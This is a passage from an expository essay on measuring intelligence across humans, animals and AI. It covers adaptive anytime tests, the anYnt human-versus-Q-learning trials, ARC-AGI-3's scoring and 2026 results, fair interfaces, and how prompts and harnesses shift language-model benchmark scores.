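They suggest giving an unknown subject the timed version first and then the untimed one. A subject that does badly on the first and very well on the second is intelligent but slow. The subject that scored 0.11 because of its 35 empty rounds might score 0.5 on the untimed version. A subject that does well only on the timed version probably owes its score to acting often. Examiners could also calculate separate scores for potential and speed from the record of a single timed test, which would preserve more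 information than one number.

In both versions, the environment unrealistically waits for the subject. Gavane (2014), in *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence*, proposes a measure in which the environment can change at any step of the subject's computation. If the subject thinks for too long, its situation changes before it acts, so computing time affects the score without any special rule. Gavane shows that a subject's intelligence, measured this way, depends on how much it can compute in parallel, which seems right for a robot in traffic but much less so for a mathematician.

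*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) extends item response theory to estimate a language model's ability from both whether its answers are correct and how much reasoning it writes before answering. In most of the paper's comparisons, this method estimated ability more accurately than ordinary item response theory from the same number of questions. The length of the reasoning serves as a measure of time that doesn't depend on the computer's speed, which avoids one objection to counting seconds.

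### Does the score settle down?

An anytime test should give a more accurate score the longer it runs, but it isn't clear that this one does. Suppose a subject is fast enough to act from the start, solves everything up to complexity 10 perfectly, and does no better than chance above that. It earns 1 in each of the first six rounds, which raises the level to 11.4, and about 0 from then on. A reward of 0 leaves the level unchanged, and the level falls only when the subject does worse than chance, so the test doesn't go back to tasks that the subject can do.

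After 50 rounds this subject has a score of 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12, and after 100 rounds it has 0.06. A far more able subject, perfect up to complexity 1,000, earns 1 in 18 rounds, so it scores 0.36 after 50 rounds and 0.18 after 100. The scores rank the two subjects correctly, but both shrink towards 0 as the test continues. A subject could even raise its score by failing on purpose. If the weaker subject cycled between rewards of 1 and −2/3 just below its limit, it would have about 0.25 after 50 rounds, twice what it gets without failing on purpose.

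If Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that complex environments contain simple ones, an able subject would earn slightly more than 0 even in environments far above its level, and its scores would settle at a positive number. The idea of an anytime score depends on this, but their paper does not confirm it for environments drawn using Ktmax.

The level reached can't replace the average as the score, because the algorithm raises the level whenever the environments run out. In their table of expected results, even a random program reaches an infinite level if the test goes on forever. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later described the test's result, in 2013, as a measure of how far a subject can get in complexity and speed. That would arguably be a better score than the average reward the algorithm returns, but it would need a different rule for changing levels.

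Hernández-Orallo later devised a scoring method that needs no adaptation. It defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that does the task acceptably well, and it adds up the subject's success rates at every level of difficulty. The total is always finite. For example, a subject whose own program is 80 bits long can't do acceptably well on a task of difficulty 90, because the shortest program that can is 90 bits long. This removes the problem of the shrinking average, though an examiner with limited time still has to decide which levels to test first.

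Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also leave open how long it would take to assess a human or an ape properly, and whether that would be practical. We can make a rough estimate for the untimed version by using the average of 4 seconds per action that Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) allow in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. The first 11 environments would take 272 interactions, or about 18 minutes, but the subject gets only a handful of interactions in most of them. Round 17 is the first to allow a thousand interactions, the number that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered enough for an environment of complexity 5. By the end of that round, a person would have been working for three and a half hours. Some people might agree to this, but a chimpanzee can't be told why it should continue.

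The test that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built avoids the problem by being short and fixed. It has seven environments and 350 interactions, which they meant to take about 20 minutes. They say their prototype "is not anytime" and doesn't adapt its complexity to the subject, so its results are evidence about the environments but don't test the adaptive procedure.

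## What happened when people and programs took interactive tests

The seven environments in that prototype come from the general class that Hernández-Orallo hoped would be unbiased. Each is a set of cells joined by one-way connections. The subject chooses from the same list of actions in every cell, and each action takes it along one of the connections. The connections follow no overall plan, so action 1 may lead from cell 3 to cell 5 and from cell 5 to cell 2. The designer only has to make sure that the subject can always either stay or move, and can get from any cell to any other.

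Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a random network, in which nobody should start with an advantage. They rejected a flat grid with left, right, up and down because people and many animals have an inborn ability to find their way around such a space, and a programmer can build the same ability into a machine. A grid might also put blind people at a disadvantage.

Two objects in the network, called Good and Evil, produce the rewards. Good leaves a positive reward in each cell it visits, and Evil leaves an equally large negative one. The subject collects whatever is in the cell it moves to. In the full version the rewards fade, for instance by half at every step, so Good and Evil leave trails. Both run the same program and start in different cells, chosen at random. A subject that moves at random therefore meets Good and Evil equally often and averages 0, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended.

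In principle, the program that controls Good and Evil can be anything a computer can run, and it can react to the subject. For the trials, the team used a much simpler program, in which Good and Evil ignore the subject and repeat a fixed list of actions, such as 201210200 ("take action 2, stay put, take action 1" and so on). Rewards disappear after one step, so the subject earns something only by being in the same cell as Good. All three move at the same moment, so the subject has to work out where Good will go next, because Good may have just left its current cell when the subject gets there.

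This is harder than the short list suggests, because the subject sees where Good is but not the list of actions. After one pass through the list, Good may be in a different cell from where it started, in which case the same actions take it along a different route.

### Twenty people and a table of numbers

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave this test to 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person went through seven environments of three to nine cells, with 20 steps in the smallest and 80 in the largest. Good and Evil followed a list of actions that was on average as long as the number of cells, so they went through it roughly seven to nine times.

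The participants read short instructions with only what they needed to know. On the screen, the cells were coloured squares, and a thick border marked the ones they could move to. An upward arrow in a green circle stood for a positive reward and a downward arrow in a red circle for a negative one. The team gave Good and Evil neutral symbols, because people would have known to avoid a skull and crossbones. The participants had to find out which symbol was Good and which was Evil.

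The team gave the same environments to Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning program. Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each action in each arrangement of the subject, Good and Evil in the cells. It usually picks the action with the highest number, then adjusts that number according to the reward. Every number started at 2. If an action led to Good, its number rose to about 2.035, provided that the next arrangement was also new. If it led to an empty cell, the number fell to 1.985, and if it led to Evil, to 1.935. When the same arrangement came up again, the program tended to repeat an action that had led to Good and replace one that had not, without ever detecting that there was a pattern.

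| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and score | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Random behaviour scores 0 and the maximum is 1, so neither the people nor the program did very well. The difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.506). If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. With only 20 people, this does not prove that they are equal. The published figures are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.05 in favour of people to about 0.09 in favour of the program. They do rule out a large human advantage on this test, which most people would have expected.

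The number of cells made no significant difference either, perhaps because the larger environments also lasted longer. The team estimated complexity by compressing the list of actions with an ordinary file-compression method and measuring the length of the result. Both people and the Q-learning program scored lower as this estimate rose, but it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's scores and 20% in the program's. For a given number of cells, the correlation was always significant for the program but only sometimes for people. The estimate is crude because most of the lists had fewer than ten actions, which leaves little to compress. It may reflect little more than the length of the list.

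A companion study tested only programs, and for much longer. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps in each of several hundred environments, with lists of about 100 actions. At four seconds a step, a person would need 11 hours for one environment. The study compared Q-learning with a program that moved at random, a "follower" that moved to Good's cell if it was adjacent and otherwise moved at random, and an "oracle" that looked up where Good would be next.

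In one environment with eight cells, the random program ended with a score of 0, the follower near 0.5, Q-learning at about 0.625 and the oracle at about 0.83. Q-learning took a long time to overtake the follower, and even longer in environments with more cells. Across many environments, only Q-learning's score fell clearly as complexity rose.

This is how a good measure of difficulty should affect a subject that learns. But complexity barely affected the follower and the oracle. Like the Perl program that passed IQ tests, they had built-in knowledge, in their case of which object was Good.

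### Why people did no better

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so when its scores did not differ from people's, they inferred that the test was not general enough. In their 2012 paper on the prototype, which they call Λone, they write that the lack of a difference was "not surprisingly" the result. They offer several explanations, some better than others.

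The comparison favoured the program because the team tuned it beforehand. They tried 400 combinations of its two settings, which control how fast it learns and how much it values later rewards, on 1,000 random environments each, with 10,000 steps in every environment. That gave the program four billion steps of practice, while the people had none. But the practice only set those two numbers, and the program still had to learn each new environment from the beginning, so I would not expect the tuning to explain the whole result.

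The environments were also simple. The universal distribution makes short patterns much more likely than long ones, and Good and Evil never react to what the subject does. Good and Evil can't share a cell, so even with nine cells there are only 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 possible arrangements of the subject, Good and Evil, and Q-learning can keep a table with a value for every action in each one. More complex environments would not necessarily help people, though, because the participants already found some of the longer patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with more steps.

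People also bring expectations from the ordinary world, where a step left followed by a step right takes you back to where you started. The random network was designed to remove this advantage, and it may even have made it a handicap. Nothing a participant learned in one environment helped in the next, although people are supposed to be much better than Q-learning at building on what they have learned. The test also had no social element, since the only other agents, Good and Evil, did not react to the participant. The team concluded that environments should give more weight to cumulative learning, social abilities and agents that react.

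All these explanations assume that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so a test that doesn't show this must be faulty. The assumption is reasonable, since Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, but it fits poorly with a test meant to avoid human reference points. If the designers keep changing the environments until people score highest, they have brought the human standard back in. Alternatively, the test may have measured a real ability, learning small arbitrary worlds quickly, for which people have no special talent.

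In the same year, Legg and a colleague, Joel Veness, built another practical version of universal intelligence, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) examines whether the definition could be used in practice to measure real agents. The test estimates the infinite sum by running an agent in a random sample of environments, each a randomly generated program. This is closer to the original formula than the network of cells is, but it has the weakness that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had criticised, since most randomly drawn programs are simple. The test is also designed for artificial agents, so it can't show how people would do in the same environments.

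### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The closest recent equivalent to these trials, ARC-AGI-3, took the opposite approach to the human standard. It is a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles asked the subject to infer a rule from a few examples, while the new games require it to act. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the subject sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A language model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

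Q-learning received a reward after every step, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 gets no sign of success until it completes a level. The player has to guess the goal, and the Foundation counts this as one of the four abilities it tests, along with exploring, modelling the environment, and planning.

A team of game developers designed the games by hand. They used only the kind of early human knowledge that Chollet had proposed, along with basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. They excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as a green light for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The anYnt team had found this kind of cumulative learning missing from its own test.

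The Foundation also used some checks that resemble the ideas of 2010. A program acting at random should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some allowance for the first level. In one game, the Foundation calculated that the chance of winning the first level at random was exactly 1 in 355. To check that two games were different enough, the developers asked whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical use of program length, but it only catches games that are nearly the same, because when the two separate programs are equally long, the joint program must be no longer than either of them.

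Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it without help. Many games had six or more completions. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that some people solved each game, though as many as eight of the ten could have failed it.

### How the scoring works

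The score for a level depends on how many actions the subject needs compared with people:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ subject's actions)²

The scoring squares the ratio of the human baseline to the subject's number of actions, so a subject that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This penalizes subjects that try everything. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a subject that completes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, since it could then get at most 4% for that level.

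At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of the ten first-time players, and a level was worth at most 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the version of its paper dated 20 April 2026, the Foundation instead uses the upper-median player among those who completed the level, and it gives extra credit for beating this player, up to 1.15 times human efficiency. If the second-best player needed 20 actions, the upper-median player 30 and the model 40, this change would raise the model's score for the level from 25% to about 56%.

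Both baselines leave out the people who gave up or got stuck. An average visitor to the testing centre would score less than 100%, so a model that scores 60% may not be as far behind ordinary people as it looks.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that change the game, so people and models can think between moves for as long as they like, at any cost. Its score leaves out speed, which the 2010 test treated as part of intelligence, at least in its timed version. The Foundation publishes the cost of each run next to the score.

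### From below 1% to 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. The Foundation's revised paper lists Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Scores this close to zero are almost useless for ranking the models. An adaptive test is meant to solve this problem by offering easier tasks.

The Foundation then studied 160 recorded games by two newer models, which also scored below 1%. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations into an understanding of the game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 found that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container first to reproduce a picture. Models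 also mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout and other games from their training data, and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

Scores then rose, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.2% by the end of July. On 3 September, the Foundation announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software from OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

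Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the Foundation released on 4 December. The two sets of figures together look like this:

| Model | Date of results | Standard software | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

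GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Tufa Labs won the Foundation's contest for open-source systems, which have to run offline, with 72.56%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that contestants had one graphics processor and nine hours. Less than nine months earlier, the best models could hardly complete a level.

### The software around the model

The two columns of scores in the table differ because they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. OpenAI's adapter keeps the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

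OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, not three times as in the title, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs.

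The effect was even stronger for GPT-6 Astra, which gained far more from remembering what it had already worked out than from thinking harder about each move. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's adapter, it scored above 98% at every setting from medium to maximum, and 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

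The Foundation originally refused to use any special harness for its official scores, because people can put their own understanding of a game into the software, much as Sanghi and Dowe put the rules of IQ questions into their Perl program. The Foundation showed this with a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recordings of human players. In a less extreme case, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

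Keeping a model's reasoning is different, because it adds no knowledge about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out software made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports the settings and the cost. He admits that this could make comparisons between companies less fair.

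The right score depends on the comparison. The human testers remembered their earlier thinking, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness treats all models alike, which makes it better for comparing companies, but it also measures how well each model performs after losing its earlier reasoning. A universal test requires an exact description of the subject, and the name "GPT-6 Astra" is not enough here because the score also depends on the setup.

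### ARC-AGI-3 and the test of 2010

ARC-AGI-3 and the adaptive test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed both use interactive environments without language and leave the subject to discover the task for itself, but they differ in nearly every other way.

| | Test of 2010 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of environments | A computer draws them at random | Developers design them by hand |
| Difficulty | Calculated from the program's length and response time | Planned by designers and checked with human players |
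| Adaptation | Complexity rises and falls with the subject's rewards | All subjects get the same levels in the same order |
| Feedback | A reward after every action | Completing a level |
| Meaning of the scale | 0 for random behaviour, 1 for the maximum reward | 0 for completing nothing, 100% for matching the human baseline |

The two approaches to difficulty are almost opposites. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrated their procedure with a row of cups that gets longer as the subject succeeds. The Foundation considers it a design mistake to build a game on a single idea that only grows in size, and it wants difficulty to come from combining ideas. Its method produces more interesting games, but it gives no number for a level's difficulty before people have played it, and it depends on designers who can keep thinking of new games.

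ARC-AGI-3 adapts in a weak sense, since a subject that can't complete the second level never sees the third. But it has nothing easier for a subject that fails the first level and nothing harder for one that completes them all. Scores clustered near 0% at launch, and the best current scores cluster near 100%. At both ends the test stops distinguishing between subjects, which the 2010 requirements were meant to prevent.

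Much of the difference between the results of 2011 and those of March 2026 comes from the human baseline. In 2011, Q-learning matched people in random environments that nobody had selected. In 2026, models far more capable than Q-learning scored almost nothing in games that the Foundation had kept only because people could solve them. That selection created part of the gap, but the gap still matters because the games require learning that builds on itself and the models made real errors. Together, the results show how much the choice of environments can affect whether people or programs score higher.

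The Foundation says that it wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and human ability, and that this gap moves, so every new generation of models needs a new test. It doesn't claim that its standard is universal. Hernández-Orallo had predicted this race between tests and models in *AI Evaluation*. The Foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which Faisal describes as a test of whether systems can create genuinely new ideas. Ten members of the public could show how many moves a puzzle needs, but they will be less useful as a baseline for inventing something new.

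## Giving one test to very different subjects

In the 2011 trial, people and Q-learning faced the same environments, but people saw coloured squares and symbols while the program received the same information as data. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo show one of these situations as a string of characters and as a picture. A short program can convert either version into the other, so they contain the same information, yet people would typically score much better with the picture. If the participants had seen only the strings, Q-learning would probably have beaten them.

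The interface is whatever carries a task to the subject and brings the subject's actions back. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's 2013 paper, published in a journal in 2014 as *How universal can an intelligence test be?*, describes a universal test as one fixed task with an unlimited number of interfaces. A person might get pictures, a program might get symbols, and a dolphin might get sounds. The choice of interface can help or hinder the subject. Dolphins communicate with whistles and locate things by the echoes of their clicks, so sounds of the wrong pitch or duration may be only noise to them.

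Testers can also miss a subject's replies. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, and the people around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Before then, she would have got the lowest possible score on any ordinary test.

### What makes an interface fair

A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. Requiring the translation to be a bijection, which pairs each state of the task with exactly one signal and can be reversed without loss, is too weak a rule by itself. If the task is to multiply 17 by 23 and the interface shows "17, 391", the translation is reversible, because 391 divided by 17 is 23, but it also gives the subject the answer. A secret code is reversible too, and it could make an easy task impossibly hard. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that a translation can involve computation and that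 the rule therefore needs further limits, but they don't say exactly what these should be.

Time is also part of the interface. The adaptive test of 2010 already adjusted working time, which is how long the subject has to respond. Most tests ignore exposition time, which is how long the information stays visible. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the chimpanzee Ayumu can note where the numbers 1 to 9 are on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to catch even one. A memory test at that speed would rank Ayumu above most people, but showing the numbers for ten seconds might well reverse the order.

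### The best score over many configurations

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call a choice of timing and resolution a configuration. Resolution here means how finely, and in what form, the signal presents the task. They then define a more universal test in terms of a less universal one:

U(π) = the maximum, over all configurations θ, of Υ(π, θ)

Υ(π, θ) is subject π's total score over all the tasks in the less universal test when the examiner gives the test in configuration θ until the score settles. U(π) is the subject's best total score across all configurations.

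Take the game with a white ball, a black ball and three buttons, in which a perfect player averages 1 and random pressing averages 0. Suppose that one person plays it in three configurations:

| How the examiner shows the cells | Time on screen | Person's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| String of letters | 0.05 seconds | 0.0 |
| String of letters | 5 seconds | 0.4 |
| Coloured pictures | 5 seconds | 0.9 |

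Suppose a person takes the same test through three interfaces, and the score is the best result, 0.9. The mean of the three results is 0.43, but the mean depends on how many bad interfaces the examiner included. Adding seven unreadable ones would cut it to 0.13 and leave the maximum at 0.9. A program that reads strings might score 1 with the first two interfaces and 0 with the third. If both subjects had to use the same interface, the choice of interface would decide which one scored higher. Comparing each subject's best result instead gives 0.9 for the person and 1 for the program.

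An examiner could try three configurations one after another. But ten resolutions, ten exposition times and ten working times make 1,000 configurations, and a one-hour test would leave 3.6 seconds for each. The examiner has to use the results so far to decide what to try next, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that universal tests must adapt. In their procedure, the examiner picks a task, a configuration and a time slot based on all earlier results, tests the subject, records the outcome and starts again. It makes sense to keep the configuration and try a harder task after a good result, but after a bad one the examiner can't tell whether to change the task or the configuration.

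A test that stops early has probably missed the best configuration, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect it to underestimate the subject. A short test can also overestimate. Suppose the examiner tries 100 configurations of the ball game on a subject that presses at random, with 25 presses in each. The true score is 0 in every configuration, but the best of the 100 averages will typically be about 0.4. The formula avoids this by letting each score settle before taking the highest. A real examiner would have to test the best-scoring configuration again and count only the new result.

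### Five levels of universality

How much the examiner has to search depends on what the examiner knows at the start. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo arrange the possibilities in five levels:

1. **The examiner knows everything needed:** the subject, its rewards, the channel (such as a screen or sound) and the right configuration. An ordinary IQ test for literate adults is at this level.
2. **The configuration is unknown.** The examiner has a working channel but does not know what speed or resolution suits the subject. This level brings in subjects with unfamiliar time scales, such as plants, which some researchers credit with a kind of cognition much slower than that of animals.
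3. **The channel is unknown too.** The examiner knows that food motivates an animal but not whether it will respond to light, sound, smell or touch. Locked-in patients roughly fit here, since the people around them know who they are but not how to reach them.
4. **The rewards are unknown too.** This adds unfamiliar species, and also users of social networks, where Hernández-Orallo sees no clear notion of reward because people are there for fun or company.
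5. **Even the subject is unknown.** The examiner has only a place in which something intelligent may exist. This adds hidden agents in a virtual world, extraterrestrials, and swarms whose intelligence belongs to the group and to none of its members.

Real cases can fall between levels, for instance when the examiner knows the rewards but only part of the configuration.

Up to the third level, the examiner can use rewards to get the subject's attention. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest starting with tasks so easy that the subject sometimes succeeds by accident. With three buttons, a chimpanzee that doesn't understand the task still gets about a third of the bananas, which may be enough to make it look for a rule.

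At the fourth level, the examiner first has to work out what the subject wants by watching its habits and seeing which changes it resists. They mention information-theoretic tools that might partly automate this, but leave open whether such tools work in general. The method is also circular, because to infer a goal from behaviour, the examiner has to assume the subject has some skill in pursuing it. An animal that keeps walking past the food may not be hungry, or it may be hungry and bad at finding food, and these two explanations imply opposite scores.

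For a subject at the fifth level, they propose looking for signals of intermediate complexity. A very regular signal suggests something like a pulsar, and a patternless one suggests background noise. A message should have structure that isn't just repetition, with later parts building on earlier ones. The method would miss some messages, since a perfectly compressed text looks like noise to anyone without the key. Interaction makes the search easier, because the examiner can send something and see whether the signal changes.

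An unknown time scale is easier to handle than an unknown form of signal, because growing time slots like those of the 2010 test soon reach almost any speed. All possible pictures, sounds and smells can't be ordered in this way, so the examiner can't tell whether the next attempt is closer to the right one. Researchers who study animal cognition have sometimes needed decades to find a suitable setup, and often ask zoo keepers which rewards a particular animal likes. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the measurement at most semi-computable, because the examiner can keep raising the estimate but can never be certain that no better configuration remains. Limiting the length and running time of the configurations would make the problem computable, but solving it could still be slow.

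A clever examiner who improvises may find a good configuration faster than a standard procedure would, but two such examiners may reach different results, and either may be unfair. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo prefer a standard procedure that adapts a great deal. They think that a universal test of everything in the physical world, in a reasonable time, is only "a theoretical idea", but that universal tests for restricted settings, such as a simple virtual world, may still be possible. This is a considerable and sensible retreat from the ambition of 2010.

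### Measuring what a subject could become

A long search may also change the subject being tested. An animal that spends months with an examiner who tries one setup after another may learn a good deal about being tested, and perhaps about the tasks. Its best score then mixes what it could do at the beginning with what it learned during the search. The examiner can often avoid this with an artificial subject by resetting it before each new setup, but an animal can't be reset.

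Some examiners would want to measure the capacity to learn itself. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) observe in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. A potential ability usually refers to how quickly a subject would attain the ability and how likely it is to do so. They define permanent and temporary potentials separately, both for machines that interact with their surroundings and for machines that don't.

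A definition of potential intelligence has to include how likely a system is to become intelligent, and how quickly. For every universal machine, meaning one that can imitate any other, some series of inputs would make it as intelligent as anyone likes. If potential meant only that some education would work, every universal machine would have the maximum, and a laptop would have as much potential as a gifted child. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether people, who are universal machines in a sense, could also acquire any ability given unlimited time.

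Suppose that subject A scores 0.5 today and would still score 0.5 after ten hours of practice, while subject B scores 0.2 today and would score 0.8 after the same practice. An examiner who needs the work done this afternoon should prefer A, and one who is choosing an apprentice should prefer B. Neither the current score nor the potential score is the subject's real intelligence. B's potential score of 0.8 also depends on the ten hours and on what B practised. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe similarly find that potential abilities depend on how the environments are distributed. It seems best to report current ability first, with resets where possible, and then potential as a second score with a description of the training.

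This distinction also limits what can count as a configuration. If an interface may contain any message, it may contain complete instructions for the task. The search for the best configuration then becomes a search for the best way to teach the subject, and the subject's maximum score will reflect the examiner's knowledge.

### Prompts, formats and tools in AI tests

Most tests of language models are at the second level, because the examiner knows the subject and can communicate with it through text, but doesn't know which wording and format suit the model.

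Changing one character in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from history to mathematics. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The scores of three smaller models varied by 18 to 29 percentage points, and any of the three could rank first depending on the character. The scores of a larger version of one model varied no less. Telling the model which separator the prompt used helped, and raised one model's score by 14 points. This information gives no hint about the answers, so it meets the requirement for a fair interface.

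Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, came close to computing the maximum in the formula. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods, including the benchmark's usual prompt, and the best method raised scores by about 6 points on average. The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% with the usual prompt, but with each model's best prompt o3 Mini scored 78.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%.

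Two of the methods searched automatically for good instructions or examples, using questions separate from the test. But the final choice among the five methods used the test results, so the 6 points are probably a slight overestimate. The search added almost nothing once the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. o3 Mini, which already reasoned before answering, gained least. Leading models now usually reason before answering too, so this gain has probably shrunk.

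The formula adds up the results on all tasks before taking the maximum, so it uses the best prompt for the whole test rather than the best prompt for each question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that one phrasing is rarely best or worst for all questions, and that the fit between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples. But picking the best prompt for each question would reward guessing. A subject that guesses at random among four options, with ten phrasings per question, will get at least one guess right on 94% of the questions.

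For agents, the configuration also includes the harness, the same kind of software that changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.4 points from changing the model. Part of that gap came from poor connections between harness and benchmark, a smaller version of Kate Allatt's problem. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), one harness in the experiment scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

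Other comparisons find much smaller differences between harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, though the text the model processed per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), no harness was best for all ten models. If that is typical, testing every model with the same harness favours some of them, which is the argument for using each model's best score across harnesses.

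Tools raise a harder question, because they add something the model lacks. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of a set of tasks about real PDF documents, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Code execution supplies computation and web search supplies facts, so by the 2013 criterion a model with tools is better described as a different subject than as the same subject with a better interface. A search can also supply the answer itself. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on a very hard general exam without tools and 64.7% with them. To guard against copied answers, according to the page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and counted answers taken from such sources as wrong.

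Some evaluators deal with this by measuring the variation. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, gives each task in two formats with five prompts each, and *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports the gap between the best and worst formats as a separate score. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the variation due to the model, the harness, the fit between the two, and chance differences between repeated runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead recommends that studies publish the exact prompt template, the settings, the number of prompts tried and the rule for combining results, and that they report when a ranking reverses under reasonable changes.

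The number of prompts tried matters most when a tester reports a maximum score. Companies know their own models and can search for longer than an outside tester. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) puts the resulting advantage of company-reported scores over the best open-source results at 2–4% on one family of programming tests, and attributes it to software and computing effort, not to the models' capability. This advantage would disappear with unlimited searching, as in the formula. In a real test, the examiner would have to give each model the same search budget and publish that budget with the score.

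## What a score refers to: difficulty, scales and comparison groups

Even after finding a subject's best interface, an examiner who reports a score of 60% still has to explain what 60% means. An IQ score is relative to a norm group, a large sample of people who take the test first. If the norm group averages 30 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5, a person with 35 correct answers has an IQ of 115. If the norm group had averaged 35, the same answers would give an IQ of 100.

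Psychologists usually estimate the difficulty of a question from people's answers too. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that psychologists need answers from a group to tell how hard a question is, whether they use the share of correct answers or item response theory.

### Why machines make a poor norm group

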